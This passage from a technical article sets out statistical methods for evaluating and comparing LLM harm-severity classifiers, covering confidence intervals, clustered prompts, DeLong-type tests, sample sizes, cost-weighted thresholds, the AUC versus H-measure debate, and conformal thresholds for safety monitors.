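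Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Harmonics* against one possible response to these failures, measuring harm on a numerical scale. They say that precise numbers for AI harms are often arbitrary or inconsistent, and that people can agree on the order of harms without agreeing on the distances between them. For example, annotators may agree that financial loss is worse than a minor inconvenience and that bodily harm is worse than both, but not on how much worse. Ordinal labels record the order and leave out the disputed distances.

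Their framework ranks categories of harm, not AI outputs. It uses 816 annotations of real incidents, each recording the kind of harm and the group affected. The severity label belongs to the group, and an illustrative order of nine groups runs from artists at the bottom to the general public at the top. On a scale from 0 to 1, political and economic harms scored highest for severity, at 0.85, and financial and business harms scored lowest, at 0.51.

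To test robustness, Vei and colleagues randomly swapped neighbouring groups up to five times. The order of the categories hardly changed, with rank correlations of at least 0.97. They also calculated each category's score under the most and least favourable group orders. The score ranged from 0.13 to 0.86 for political and economic harms, and from 0.35 to 0.67 for financial and business harms. Small disagreements about group order therefore have little effect on the result, but large ones can overturn it. With severity labels, people may well disagree that much about how to order harms from different topics.

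The framework is also less ordinal than claimed. It scores a category by taking the average rank of the affected groups, subtracting one half, and dividing by the number of groups. Averaging ranks treats them as equally spaced, and the swaps don't test that assumption.

The argument for ordinal labels is still sound, because numerical ratings would not remove any of the four problems. A score of 60 for privacy may not mean the same as 60 for profanity, raters use a scale from 0 to 100 differently, their numbers also contain errors, and the results would still depend on the mix of outputs. Raters would also have to judge how far apart two harms are, which they may have no basis for doing. When nobody can measure the harm, ordinal labels are safer, provided the evaluator counts only pairs whose order the labels can support.

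## Sampling error and comparing two classifiers

A coefficient computed from one test set would differ on another sample of outputs. Its standard error is the typical size of that variation. If the errors are roughly normal, an interval extending two standard errors on either side of the estimate contains the true value about 95% of the time.

### The rarest level sets the limit

For a classifier with no skill and no tied scores, the variance of an AUC computed from *m* severe and *n* harmless outputs is

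$$\text{Var}(\text{AUC}) = \frac{m + n + 1}{12\,mn}.$$

The table shows its square root, the standard error.

| Severe outputs | 500 harmless outputs | 5,000 harmless outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.130 | 0.129 |
| 20 | 0.066 | 0.065 |
| 50 | 0.043 | 0.041 |
| 100 | 0.032 | 0.029 |
| 200 | 0.024 | 0.021 |

With five severe outputs, a useless classifier could easily get an AUC of 0.70 by chance, and ten times as many harmless outputs would hardly make that less likely. In the simulations in *Behavior of prediction performance metrics with rare events* (2025), the bias and variability of the AUC, and the reliability of its confidence intervals, likewise depended on the size of the smaller class and not on how rare that class was.

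Published standard errors can understate how much AUC varies between test sets when positives are rare. In *Reporting accuracy of rare event classifiers*, the average AUC in simulated sets of 1,000 cases stayed near 0.76 as the share of positives fell from 50% to 2.5%, and the reported standard error rose only from 0.001 to 0.005. Those standard errors are probably for the average over 100 simulated sets. If so, the AUC from a single set with 25 positives would have a standard error about ten times as large, roughly 0.05.

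Ties reduce the variance of a no-skill classifier's AUC. Walz and colleagues show that in large samples they multiply it by 1 − γ, where γ is the chance that three random outputs all have the same score. For example, LlamaGuard3 flags about 76% of the 299 level 3 and 259 level 4 responses in BingoGuard's test set. The resulting ties lower the standard error from 0.025 to 0.018, so the model's pairwise AUC of 0.49 for these levels is indistinguishable from chance.

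Skill usually reduces the variance too, but not always. Suppose a classifier scores 80% of severe outputs above every harmless one and the other 20% below every harmless one. Its true AUC is 0.80. With five severe outputs, the standard error is 0.18, which is larger than that of a classifier with no skill.

### A precise total with an unmeasured part

Suppose a test set has 500 outputs at level 0, 300 at level 1, 150 at level 2 and 5 at level 3. They form 274,750 pairs of outputs at different levels, of which 4,750, or 1.7%, include a level-3 output. For a classifier with no skill, the standard error is 0.016 for the C-index and 0.130 for $A_{03}$.

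The C-index looks precise because the five level-3 outputs barely affect it. Moving all of them from the top of the ranking to the bottom would lower it by 0.017, about one standard error. An evaluator should therefore report a separate interval for each pairwise AUC that includes the top level.

The number of pairs doesn't show how precise the C-index is either, because the pairs aren't independent. Each output takes part in hundreds of pairs, and one badly scored output can put all of its pairs in the wrong order. The standard error is therefore larger than the 0.001 it would be if all 274,750 pairs were independent.

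### A confidence interval by resampling

The bootstrap estimates sampling error by treating the test set as a stand-in for the stream of outputs it came from. If the outputs are independent, the procedure has three steps:

1. Draw as many outputs as the test set contains, at random and with replacement, keeping each output's score and severity level together.
2. Compute the coefficient on this resample.
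3. Repeat a few thousand times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results as the ends of a 95% interval.

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a plain average over many questions, where a simple formula is enough, but accepts it for more complicated estimators. The C-index and the weighted coefficients are among the more complicated ones.

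Some resamples may contain no output from the top level. This happens in about 37% of resamples if the test set has one such output, 5% if it has three and 0.7% if it has five. In these resamples, the pairwise AUCs for that level are undefined, and software that numbers only the levels present will compute CPA on a shorter scale. If the evaluator chose how many outputs to include at each level, it is best to resample each level separately, which keeps every $n_i$ fixed. If the test set is a random sample of traffic, the evaluator can redraw the incomplete resamples and report how many there were. If more than a few per cent of resamples are incomplete, it is more honest to list the top-level outputs with their ranks than to give an interval.

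The bootstrap also can't reveal a kind of failure that the test set doesn't contain. If all five level-3 outputs score above every harmless one, every resample that includes any of them gives an $A_{03}$ of 1, and the interval has no width. Yet a classifier that misses 45% of level-3 outputs would have a 5% chance of catching all five. With 100 level-3 outputs, a classifier that misses 3% would have about the same chance of catching them all. Formulas based on the normal distribution have a similar problem, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against them for fewer than a few hundred data points. For a pairwise AUC, the sample size that matters is the number of outputs in the smaller level.

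### Several responses to one prompt

Test sets often include several responses to the same prompt. These responses share a topic and often much of their wording, and most harm classifiers also read the prompt. A prompt that misleads the classifier on one response may mislead it on the others, so four responses to one prompt carry less information than four responses to different prompts. In BingoGuard's test set, 279 prompts have more than one response, so at least 558 of the 988 responses share a prompt with another.

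For an average score, *GYROval* (2026) gives the usual correction, the design effect. The variance grows by a factor of

$$1 + \rho(\bar n - 1),$$

where $\bar n$ is the average number of responses per prompt and $\rho$ the correlation between responses to the same prompt. With four responses per prompt and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 2.5, so 800 responses are worth about 320 independent ones.

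Miller measured the effect on three benchmarks with Anthropic's models. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error was 3.05 times as large after allowing for shared passages. It was 1.88 times as large on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, and 1.10 times as large on RACE-H, which has about three questions per passage.

The same problem affects the AUC. *EventGPT* (Burakov, 2026) predicts the behaviour of bank customers, each of whom appears 12 times in the test data. In a simulation with this structure, the standard error of the AUC was 0.0102 when the calculation treated all observations as independent and 0.0129 when it allowed for repeated customers. A bootstrap that resampled whole customers gave 0.0132. By the design-effect formula, a correlation of about 0.05 between observations from the same customer would be enough to raise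 the standard error from 0.0102 to 0.0129.

Shared prompts can also make the usual standard error too large. Suppose each prompt has one harmless and one severe response, and the classifier scores both higher when the prompt sounds alarming. Drawing an alarming prompt adds a severe response that outranks many harmless ones, which raises the AUC, and a harmless response that outranks many severe ones, which lowers it, so the two effects partly cancel.

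Resampling whole prompts handles both cases. The evaluator draws prompts with replacement and includes all the responses to a prompt each time it is drawn. The Python library in *evalci* (2026) resamples whole groups this way for average scores. If some prompts are translations or light rewrites of each other, the evaluator should draw them together as one group.

Resampling within levels no longer works, because the responses to one prompt may be at different levels. The evaluator can instead group the prompts by their most severe response and resample prompts within each group, so that every resample includes the top level.

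The number of prompts now matters more than the number of responses. *GYROval* cites a rule of thumb that standard errors for grouped data need about 50 groups. It puts the false-positive rate of a nominal 5% test at 8% to 12% when there are 11 to 20 groups. A hundred level-3 responses to ten prompts are therefore a weak basis for a confidence interval.

### Ranking the responses to one prompt

With several responses per prompt, the evaluator can also compute the C-index using only pairs of responses to the same prompt. A classifier that reads only the prompt gives all responses to the same prompt the same score, so it gets exactly 0.5 on this measure. Its pooled C-index can still be high, because dangerous questions tend to get more dangerous answers.

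A high value within prompts is not enough either, because an operator who applies one threshold to all traffic needs scores that are comparable across prompts. The evaluator should report both values.

Yin and colleagues count mismatched queries, meaning those for which the scores and severity levels rank the responses differently. A query with four responses is more likely to be mismatched than one with two. The share of correctly ordered pairs avoids this problem, but neither measure shows how large the errors are. For example, MD-Judge gave a level-2 response about removing watermarks a score of 0.45 and a level-3 response to the same query 0.43, and both measures count this near tie as an error.

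### Two classifiers on the same outputs

When two classifiers score the same outputs, their sampling errors are usually correlated. If the severe outputs in the test set happen to be unusually blatant, both classifiers will look better than they are. The error in the difference is therefore smaller than two separate standard errors suggest. With standard errors $\text{SE}_1$ and $\text{SE}_2$ and a correlation *r* between the two errors,

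$$\text{SE}_{\text{difference}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_1^2 + \text{SE}_2^2 - 2r\,\text{SE}_1\text{SE}_2}.$$

Suppose two classifiers have AUCs of 0.85 and 0.80, each with a standard error of 0.03. Their 95% intervals overlap widely. But if the correlation *r* between the two estimates is 0.8, the standard error of the difference is only 0.019, and the gap of 0.05 is more than two and a half times as large. Checking whether the intervals overlap is therefore a poor test of whether the classifiers differ. With the bootstrap, the evaluator should compute both AUCs on each resample and take percentiles of their difference.

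Published results seldom include the correlation, but we can sometimes put limits on it. In the results from Yin and colleagues, LlamaGuard3 had 56 mismatched queries and BingoGuard had 80, a gap of 8.6 percentage points. The standard error of that gap is 1.7 points if BingoGuard's mismatched queries include all 56 of LlamaGuard3's, and 4.1 points if the two have none in common. Even in the second case, the gap is slightly more than two standard errors, so LlamaGuard3 probably ranks responses within a query better than BingoGuard. MD-Judge had 70 mismatched queries, and whether it differs reliably from LlamaGuard3 depends on how many of them the two share.

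DeLong's test, published in 1988, does this calculation for the AUC without resampling. It gives each output a placement value. For a harmful output, this is the share of harmless outputs that it outranks, and for a harmless output, it is the share of harmful outputs that outrank it, with ties counting half. The AUC is the average placement value in either group. If $v_1$ and $v_0$ are the variances of the placement values among the *m* harmful and *n* harmless outputs,

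$$\text{Var}(\text{AUC}) \approx \frac{v_1}{m} + \frac{v_0}{n}.$$

In the six-output example from the first section, the harmful outputs have placement values of 1, 0.83 and 0.67, and the harmless ones have 0.5, 1 and 1. The AUC of 0.83 has a standard error of 0.19.

Each output has two placement values, one from each classifier, and the covariance of these values within each group gives the covariance of the two AUCs. The test divides the difference in AUC by its standard error and compares the result with a standard normal distribution. Burakov adapts the method to data in which customers appear more than once by adding up each customer's contributions to the AUC before computing the variance. The same change would work for repeated prompts.

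### A test for more than two levels

Walz and colleagues extend DeLong's test to CMA, the coefficient that weights pairs by their distance in the severity ranking. They rescale CMA to run from −1 to 1, as $\text{AGC} = 2\,\text{CMA} - 1$, and use the statistic

$$\Delta_n = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,\left(\text{AGC}^{(1)} - \text{AGC}^{(2)}\right)}{\sqrt{\hat\Sigma_{11} + \hat\Sigma_{22} - 2\hat\Sigma_{12}}},$$

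where *n* is now the total number of outputs, $\hat\Sigma_{11}$ and $\hat\Sigma_{22}$ are the estimated variances for the two classifiers, and $\hat\Sigma_{12}$ is their covariance. If the two classifiers are equally good, $\Delta_n$ approximately follows a standard normal distribution. With two severity levels, the test differs from DeLong's only in how it estimates the variance.

The standard version assumes that the outputs are independent draws from one population, so it doesn't account for outputs that share a prompt. Walz and colleagues describe an adjustment for time series and apply it to weather forecasts, but outputs grouped by prompt need a different adjustment.

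The test's computing time grows with the square of the number of outputs, *n*, whereas each bootstrap resample takes time proportional to *n* log *n*. Ignoring constant factors, the test is faster than 1,000 resamples for up to about 14,000 outputs, which covers most hand-labelled test sets.

Walz and colleagues checked the test by simulating pairs of equally good predictors 100,000 times at each of five sample sizes from 50 to 5,000. A valid test should then produce *p*-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and theirs did so almost exactly, even with 50 cases. An older method that treats rank correlations as ordinary ones rejected equality too often at every sample size. The new test also worked when they rounded all the values to whole numbers, which created ties. But those outcomes followed a symmetric distribution with most cases in the middle, so the simulations provide little evidence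 about a scale where 90% of outputs are harmless and only a few are at the top.

Walz and colleagues say that recent theory allows a similar test for the C-index, but they leave it to future work. Until someone develops it, an evaluator can use the paired bootstrap for the C-index and CPA.

Comparing many classifiers increases the risk of chance findings. Seven classifiers form 21 pairs, and if all seven were equally good, about one pair would differ significantly at the 5% level on average. *evalci* corrects for the number of comparisons, and Walz and colleagues provide a single test of whether several CMA values are all equal. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) covers more than two models with grouped questions, but it models a score for each question, and a C-index is calculated from pairs of outputs, so it has no such score.

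### The test applied to answer quality

Walz and colleagues' study of language models' uncertainty is a useful example of the test, although it concerns answer quality, not harm. Its three question sets, NQ-open, SQuAD and TriviaQA, have 3,600, 10,570 and 11,322 questions. For each of 36 combinations of model, question set and correctness score, they tested whether the best of the five uncertainty measures was better than the second best. The difference was significant at the 1% level in 30 of the combinations.

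Many of these differences are tiny. For one Llama 2 model on NQ-open, values of 0.686 and 0.684 differed significantly. For GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA, values of 0.715 and 0.713 did not, even though TriviaQA has three times as many questions. This is probably because the two measures in the Llama 2 comparison rank answers almost identically, so their errors nearly cancel. In another comparison, the difference was significant even though both values rounded to 0.681. Significance means only that a difference is probably real, and a gap of 0.002 would rarely justify choosing one harm classifier over another.

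The SQuAD results need more caution. Miller lists SQuAD among the benchmarks with several related questions per passage, so its questions are not independent and the standard errors are probably too small. Walz and colleagues report that every CMA above 0.500 was significantly better than chance, including one of 0.504 on SQuAD. That CMA is only 0.004 above chance, while the no-skill standard error for 10,570 answers without ties is about 0.005. Very heavy ties in the uncertainty measure could explain the result.

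### Planning the test set

Because the rarest level limits precision, an evaluator should start by deciding how many outputs to collect at the highest severity level. *Sample size calculation to externally validate scoring systems*, a study of medical risk scores, cites 100 cases of the rarer outcome as the number suggested in the literature. Its own calibration-based method gives 42 to 430, depending on how much error is acceptable.

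For a comparison of two classifiers, we can adapt Miller's sample-size formula. If harmless outputs are plentiful, nearly all the error in the difference between two values of $A_{0K}$ comes from the top-level outputs. Let $\omega$ be the standard deviation, across those outputs, of the difference between the two classifiers' placement values. To detect a true difference of $\delta$ with 80% probability in a test at the 5% level, the evaluator needs about

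$$m = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\omega^2}{\delta^2}$$

top-level outputs. If $\omega$ is 0.2, this is 126 outputs for a difference of 0.05 and 785 for a difference of 0.02. A small pilot can provide $\omega$, and several responses per prompt usually raise the number needed.

Randomly sampling traffic is an inefficient way to collect outputs at the rare severity levels. Suppose an evaluator can label 1,000 outputs, and traffic is 90% level 0, 6% level 1, 3% level 2 and 1% level 3. The table compares the no-skill standard errors for a random sample with those for a sample of 250 outputs at each level.

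| Levels compared | Random sample | 250 at each level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0.039 | 0.026 |
| 0 and 3 | 0.092 | 0.026 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.107 | 0.026 |

Sampling equal numbers of outputs from each severity level improves even the comparison between the two most common levels. The evaluator can then reweight the pairwise AUCs to match the mix of levels in traffic, and should repeat the reweighting in every bootstrap resample.

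Oversampling is safe only if selection within a level doesn't depend on the harm scores. In *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, discarding negatives at random left the average AUC unchanged, but discarding them based on their scores changed it. Labeling only the outputs that the classifier already scores highly saves effort, but it leaves out the severe outputs that the classifier misses.

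If random search would require too many labels, the evaluator can sample outputs at different rates and record each output's sampling weight. Suppose someone labels every output that scores above 0.5 and a random 1% of the rest, and finds 40 level-3 outputs in the high-scoring group and one in the low-scoring sample. That one output represents about 100 level-3 outputs, so the classifier may be giving low scores to most of them. An estimate based on one output is very uncertain, so the next labels should go to the low-scoring group.

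## From a ranking to decisions about outputs

An operator has to turn harm scores into actions, such as blocking an output or sending it to a reviewer. Suppose three outputs are at levels 0, 1 and 2. One classifier scores them 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, and another scores them 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Both have a C-index, CPA and CMA of 1, but if the operator flags scores of 0.5 or higher, the first classifier flags nothing and the second flags both harmful outputs. A rank coefficient therefore doesn't help the operator choose a threshold.

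### How many outputs the operator can review

Even when operators ignore the scores' values and review outputs from the top of the ranking, the best classifier depends on how many outputs they can review. In the ten-output example, suppose a miss carries a loss of 1 at level 1, 10 at level 2 and 100 at level 3. The table shows the total loss from the harmful outputs that nobody reviews.

| Outputs reviewed | P | Q | R |
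|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 122 | 23 | 113 |
| 3 | 120 | 3 | 102 |
| 5 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 100 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With five reviews, P and R both miss the level-3 output, and Q misses one mild output. With six, P misses nothing, but Q still misses its mild output because it scored that output below all four harmless ones. So P is a bad choice for an operator who can review only five outputs. It is the best choice for one who can review six, even though Q is ahead of it on the C-index, CPA and CMA.

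RGA has an exact relation to these costs if the severity codes are the costs of a miss. Let *V* be the total cost of all the harmful outputs, *N* the number of outputs and *S* the sum of each output's code times its rank, as in the definition of RGA. An output with rank *r* stays unreviewed for *N* + 1 − *r* of the *N* + 1 possible numbers of reviews, from none to all. The average cost of misses over all these numbers is therefore

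$$V - \frac{S}{N+1}.$$

This is 63.3 for P, 15.4 for Q and 94.7 for R, which ranks them in the same order as their RGA values of 0.481, 0.996 and 0.143. RGA thus measures average performance for an operator who is equally likely to review nothing, everything or any number in between. Few operators are in that position, and one who expects to review five or six of every ten outputs should average over only those two rows, which gives 50 for P, 1 for Q and 100 for R.

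### Detection by level at a fixed false alarm rate

Many operators limit false alarms instead of reviews. The evaluator then finds the lowest threshold that keeps the share of harmless outputs that get flagged within the limit, and reports the detection rate at each severity level. With a limit of zero in the ten-output example, P catches all six harmful outputs. Q catches two of the three at level 1 and all the harmful outputs at higher levels. R catches all those at levels 1 and 2 but none at level 3.

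The evaluator should set the threshold on one set of outputs and measure the rates on another, because a threshold tuned to one sample usually does a little worse on the next. A strict limit on the false alarm rate also requires many harmless outputs. With 1,000 of them and a limit of 1%, the ten highest-scoring ones determine the threshold, and the actual rate could easily be anywhere from 0.4% to 1.6%.

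If the operator knows only a range of acceptable false alarm rates, a partial AUC averages over that range. Let $d_j(u)$ be the detection rate at level *j* when the false alarm rate is *u*. For false alarm rates up to $\alpha$, the partial AUC, scaled to have a maximum of 1, is

$$\text{pAUC}_j = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^{\alpha} d_j(u)\,du.$$

With $\alpha = 1$ this is the pairwise AUC $A_{0j}$. With $\alpha = 0.05$ it counts only pairs that include one of the top-scoring 5% of harmless outputs.

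Suppose classifier W catches 60% of level-3 outputs with no false alarms, and its detection rate rises steadily to 100% as the false alarm rate rises to 100%. Classifier X catches 20% until the false alarm rate reaches 10%, and then catches everything. $A_{03}$ is 0.80 for W and 0.92 for X. For false alarm rates up to 5%, the partial AUC is 0.61 for W and 0.20 for X, so an operator with that limit should prefer W. A classifier with no skill has a partial AUC of 0.025 on this scale, compared with 0.5 for the full AUC, so readers need to know the range and scaling the evaluator used.

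### Severity-weighted cost

Detection rates leave the operator to decide how many false alarms an extra detection is worth. An expected cost makes that decision explicit. Let $w_j$ be the share of level *j* in traffic, $d_j(t)$ the share of level-*j* outputs that the classifier flags at threshold *t*, $c_j$ the cost of missing one of them, and *f* the cost of a false alarm. The expected cost per output is

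$$\text{Cost}(t) = w_0\, f\, d_0(t) + \sum_{j=1}^{K} w_j\, c_j\,\bigl(1 - d_j(t)\bigr).$$

Suppose that of 1,000 outputs, 900 are at level 0, 60 at level 1, 30 at level 2 and 10 at level 3, and that the penalties for misses are the same as before.

| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Detection at levels 1, 2 and 3 | 20%, 50%, 80% | 40%, 70%, 90% |
| Cost of misses | 398 | 226 |
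| False alarm rate | 1% | 5% |
| False alarms | 9 | 45 |

Lowering the threshold reduces the severity-weighted total of misses by 172, where a missed level-1 output counts as 1, and adds 36 false alarms. This is worthwhile if a false alarm is less than 172/36, or about 4.8, times as bad as missing a level-1 output. If harmful outputs were a tenth as common, that limit would fall to about 0.43, even with the same detection and false alarm rates. Unlike computing the pairwise AUCs, comparing thresholds this way therefore requires knowing how common each severity level is in real traffic.

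The formula also implies that an ideal score would compare the expected cost of passing an output with the expected cost of flagging it, because an operator minimises the cost by flagging whenever the first is larger. Suppose a false alarm costs 1.8. An output with a 2% chance of being at level 3, and otherwise harmless, costs 2 on average to pass and 0.98 × 1.8, or 1.76, to flag. An output with a 60% chance of being at level 1 costs 0.6 to pass and 0.72 to flag. The operator should flag the first output and pass the second, but a score that estimates the probability of any harm ranks the second higher.

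The penalties assigned to errors are as hard to justify as the severity codes in RGA, so the evaluator should try several sets of penalties and report which ones change the preferred classifier or threshold.

### Hand's objection to the AUC

People usually report an AUC because they are uncertain about misclassification costs, and the AUC can be computed without them. *Measuring classifier performance* (Hand, 2009) sets out the objection mentioned in the first section, that the AUC weights these costs differently for different classifiers.

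The argument uses two classes. Let *c* be the cost of a false alarm and 1 − *c* the cost of a miss, so that *c* = 0.1 means a miss is nine times as bad. If a score of 0.3 means a 30% chance of harm, and so on for every other score, the cheapest threshold is *c* itself. An evaluator who doesn't know *c* can average the loss at the cheapest threshold over a distribution *w*(*c*) of plausible values:

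$$L = \int_0^1 \bigl[c\,\pi_0\,\text{FPR}(c) + (1-c)\,\pi_1\,(1-\text{TPR}(c))\bigr]\,w(c)\,dc,$$

where $\pi_0$ and $\pi_1$ are the shares of harmless and harmful outputs, and FPR and TPR are the false and true positive rates at threshold *c*. If *w* is the distribution of the classifier's own scores, this average becomes

$$L = 2\pi_0\pi_1(1 - \text{AUC}).$$

Ranking classifiers by AUC is then the same as ranking them by average loss, with cost ratios weighted according to each classifier's own scores. In one of Hand's examples, two ROC curves both have an AUC of 0.75, but the implied weighting gives equal costs about 70% of the weight for one curve and none for the other. Hand calls this incoherent because how bad a miss is depends on the problem, not on the classifier being tested.

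Hand's alternative, the H-measure, uses the same *w* for every classifier:

$$H = 1 - \frac{L}{L_{\max}},$$

where $L_{\max}$ is the loss of a classifier that doesn't separate the classes at all. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2021), in *Notes on the H-measure of classifier performance*, interpret *H* as the fraction by which a classifier reduces the expected minimum loss. Hand recommends choosing *w* from knowledge of the problem and also reporting a standard version in which *w* is proportional to *c*(1 − *c*), which peaks at equal costs. That peak is a strange default for rare harms. *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (2012) replaces it with an asymmetric default for unbalanced problems, whose peak is at $c = \pi_1$. If 1% of outputs are harmful, the peak is where a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm.

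AUC and the H-measure can rank the same models differently on real data. For two models of bank customers, Hand reports AUCs of 0.567 and 0.591 but H-measures of 0.038 and 0.035, so the second model is better by AUC and the first is better by H-measure. However, both models are barely better than chance, the dataset is small, and sampling error could easily explain either gap.

### The replies

Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, reject the assumption that operators choose the cheapest threshold. They consider it overly optimistic, since many users don't know how to find that threshold, and the best one on validation data may not be the best one later. They instead draw the cost ratio evenly from all possible values and, separately, take the score of a randomly chosen case as the threshold.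 If the two classes have equal weight, the expected loss is

$$\frac{1 - \text{AUC}}{2} + \frac{1}{4}.$$

The distribution of costs is now the same for every classifier, so the objection no longer applies. But a perfect ranking still has an expected loss of 1/4, because the threshold is chosen independently of the costs. This is a reasonable model of a careless operator, but a poor model of one who tunes the threshold on labelled data.

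Flach and colleagues also show that *H* is close to an older measure, the area under the cost curve, which averages the minimum loss over evenly weighted conditions. They consider Hand's weights no less arbitrary than even weights. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) also finds the H-measure's weights hard to interpret and argues for stating an explicit interval of thresholds instead.

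In their reply, *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve an appropriate...* (2013), Hand and Anagnostopoulos accept that the AUC is coherent for screening, where resources allow close investigation of a fixed share of cases and that share determines the threshold. The AUC is then an average over all possible shares, with each treated as equally likely. They consider this inappropriate because nobody planning a screening programme thinks they are as likely to examine almost everyone as hardly anyone. The same criticism applies to RGA as an average over every possible number of reviews. A partial AUC narrows the range, but they note that whether it is coherent depends on how the evaluator chooses the range and how the operator sets the threshold within it.

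Baranovski (2026), in *One Curve, Different Weights*, expresses the dispute through the Youden index, which is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate at one threshold. The AUC is one half plus the average Youden index of decision makers who each act on a random share of cases. Baranovski instead proposes fixing a policy, which sets the probability of acting at each score. The policy Youden index is the expected share of harmful cases the policy acts on minus the expected share of harmless ones. It compares all classifiers under the same policy, without calibrated scores or a judgment of how bad each type of error is.

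None of these measures accounts for differences in severity among harmful outputs. If P, Q and R each flag their top five outputs, all three have a Youden index of 5/6, even though P and R miss the level-3 output. In their 2021 notes, Hand and Anagnostopoulos describe extending the H-measure to more than two classes as an ongoing project. The nearest substitute for several severity levels is the expected cost with a stated range of costs.

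Both sides accept the AUC as a measure of how well scores separate two classes. They disagree only about using it to judge how well a classifier will perform once an operator sets a threshold.

### Classifiers that return a level

A classifier that returns a severity level in effect has thresholds built in, so an evaluator can check whether each level is right. Accuracy, the share of exact matches, ignores how far off the errors are. *A new approach in model selection for ordinal target variables* (Ballante, Uberti and Figini, 2020) compares two models on 20 cases in three ordered classes. Each model misclassifies one case, the first by two classes and the second by one. Both have an accuracy of 0.95 and a multi-class AUC of 0.956. Only their mean squared errors differ, at 0.20 for the first and 0.05 for the second.

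The mean absolute error is the average number of levels between the predicted and true labels. Quadratic weighted kappa squares these distances and compares the result with chance:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}},$$

where $O_{ij}$ is the number of outputs with true level *i* and predicted level *j*, and $E_{ij}$ is the number expected if predictions and true levels were unrelated but each level stayed as common as it is. The table applies both measures to four sets of predictions for the ten outputs.

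| Predictions | Exact matches | Mean absolute error | Weighted kappa | C-index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One level too high, up to a maximum of 3 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.97 |
| Level 1 for everything | 3 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Level 0 for the level-3 output, the rest correct | 9 | 0.3 | 0.47 | 0.80 |
| Three outputs wrong by one level each | 7 | 0.3 | 0.82 | 0.87 |

A constant prediction has a lower mean absolute error than one that ranks the outputs almost perfectly but sets every level too high. This gets worse when most outputs are harmless. On the traffic in the cost example, calling everything harmless gives a mean absolute error of only 0.15. Weighted kappa is 0 for any constant prediction. It also penalises one error of three levels as much as nine errors of one level, which is why its values for the last two rows differ so much.

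Both measures assume equal steps between levels and penalize calling a dangerous output harmless no more than calling a harmless output dangerous. An operator who disagrees with either assumption can replace the distances with a table of penalties for each combination of true and predicted level.

If a classifier gives a probability for each level, the evaluator can use the ranked probability score. Let $p_c$ be the predicted probability that the output is at level *c* or above, and let $y_c$ be 1 if it is and 0 otherwise. For one output, the score is

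$$\text{RPS} = \sum_{c=1}^{K}(p_c - y_c)^2,$$

and lower is better. Suppose the true level is 3. A classifier that puts half its probability on level 3 and half on level 2 scores 0.25, while one that puts half on level 3 and half on level 0 scores 0.75. On average, the score is best when the stated probabilities are the true ones, so it rewards calibration as well as good ordering. Computing it requires only the order of the levels. But it gives each cut equal weight, which has the same effect as assuming equal steps. When the classifier is certain of one level, the score is simply the absolute error.

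### How FlexGuard sets its thresholds

FlexGuard lets an operator serve several policies with one score. Ding and colleagues divided its scale from 0 to 100 into five severity tiers of 20 points each. An operator can take a threshold from the rubric, which gives 20 for the strict policy, 40 for the moderate one and 60 for the loose one. If no policy is stated, Ding and colleagues suggest 40. An operator with a small set of outputs labelled under the intended policy can instead try every threshold on that set and keep the one with the highest F1. The table shows the resulting F1 on FlexBench.

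| Policy | Prompts, rubric | Prompts, validation data | Responses, rubric | Responses, validation data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 80.6 | 84.0 | 75.8 | 75.8 |
| Moderate | 83.6 | 83.1 | 83.2 | 82.7 |
| Loose | 76.6 | 78.3 | 77.0 | 82.4 |

The model is the same throughout, so the threshold probably explains most of the differences between the two methods. Using validation data adds about 1.5 points on average. It slightly hurts under the moderate policy and helps most for responses under the loose policy, where it adds 5.4 points.

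That last gain may come from how Ding and colleagues made the training scores. They rescaled the model judge's scores to 0–40 for items that their source datasets labelled safe, and to 40–100 for items labelled unsafe. An unsafe item that the judge scored 35, in the low tier, therefore had a training score of 61. That is above the loose threshold, although the loose policy is supposed to allow low-tier content. After the rescaling, the rubric's thresholds no longer match its tiers exactly, and searching for thresholds on labelled data can correct for this.

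With validation data, FlexGuard averages 80.3 on responses across the three policies, compared with 77.4 for GPT-5. The paper's text gives a lead of 9.64%, but these figures, which come from its main results table, differ by 2.9 points, or 3.7%.

Choosing a threshold by F1 gives a missed extreme item the same weight as a missed item just above the policy line. F1 also falls when harmful items are rare. The classifier in the earlier example, which catches 85% of harmful items and wrongly flags 20% of safe ones, has an F1 of 82.9 under FlexBench's strict policy but only 7.9 in traffic with 1% harmful items, where 96% of its flags are false alarms. An operator should therefore choose the threshold using data with a realistic mix of items, or reweight the data to match, and minimise severity-weighted cost instead of maximising F1.

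### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

A threshold that meets a false alarm limit on validation data may, by chance, produce too many false alarms later. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) uses conformal risk control to allow for this. The paper's monitor checks a safety score at every step of a response or conversation and raises an alarm the first time the score crosses a threshold.

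To set the threshold, an operator collects *n* harmless outputs and counts how many, *k*, would raise an alarm at each candidate value. The method picks the most sensitive threshold for which

$$\frac{k+1}{n+1} \le \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the false alarm limit. With 100 harmless outputs and a limit of 5%, it allows four false alarms instead of five. A limit of 1% needs at least 99 harmless outputs, and with exactly 99 it allows no false alarms at all.

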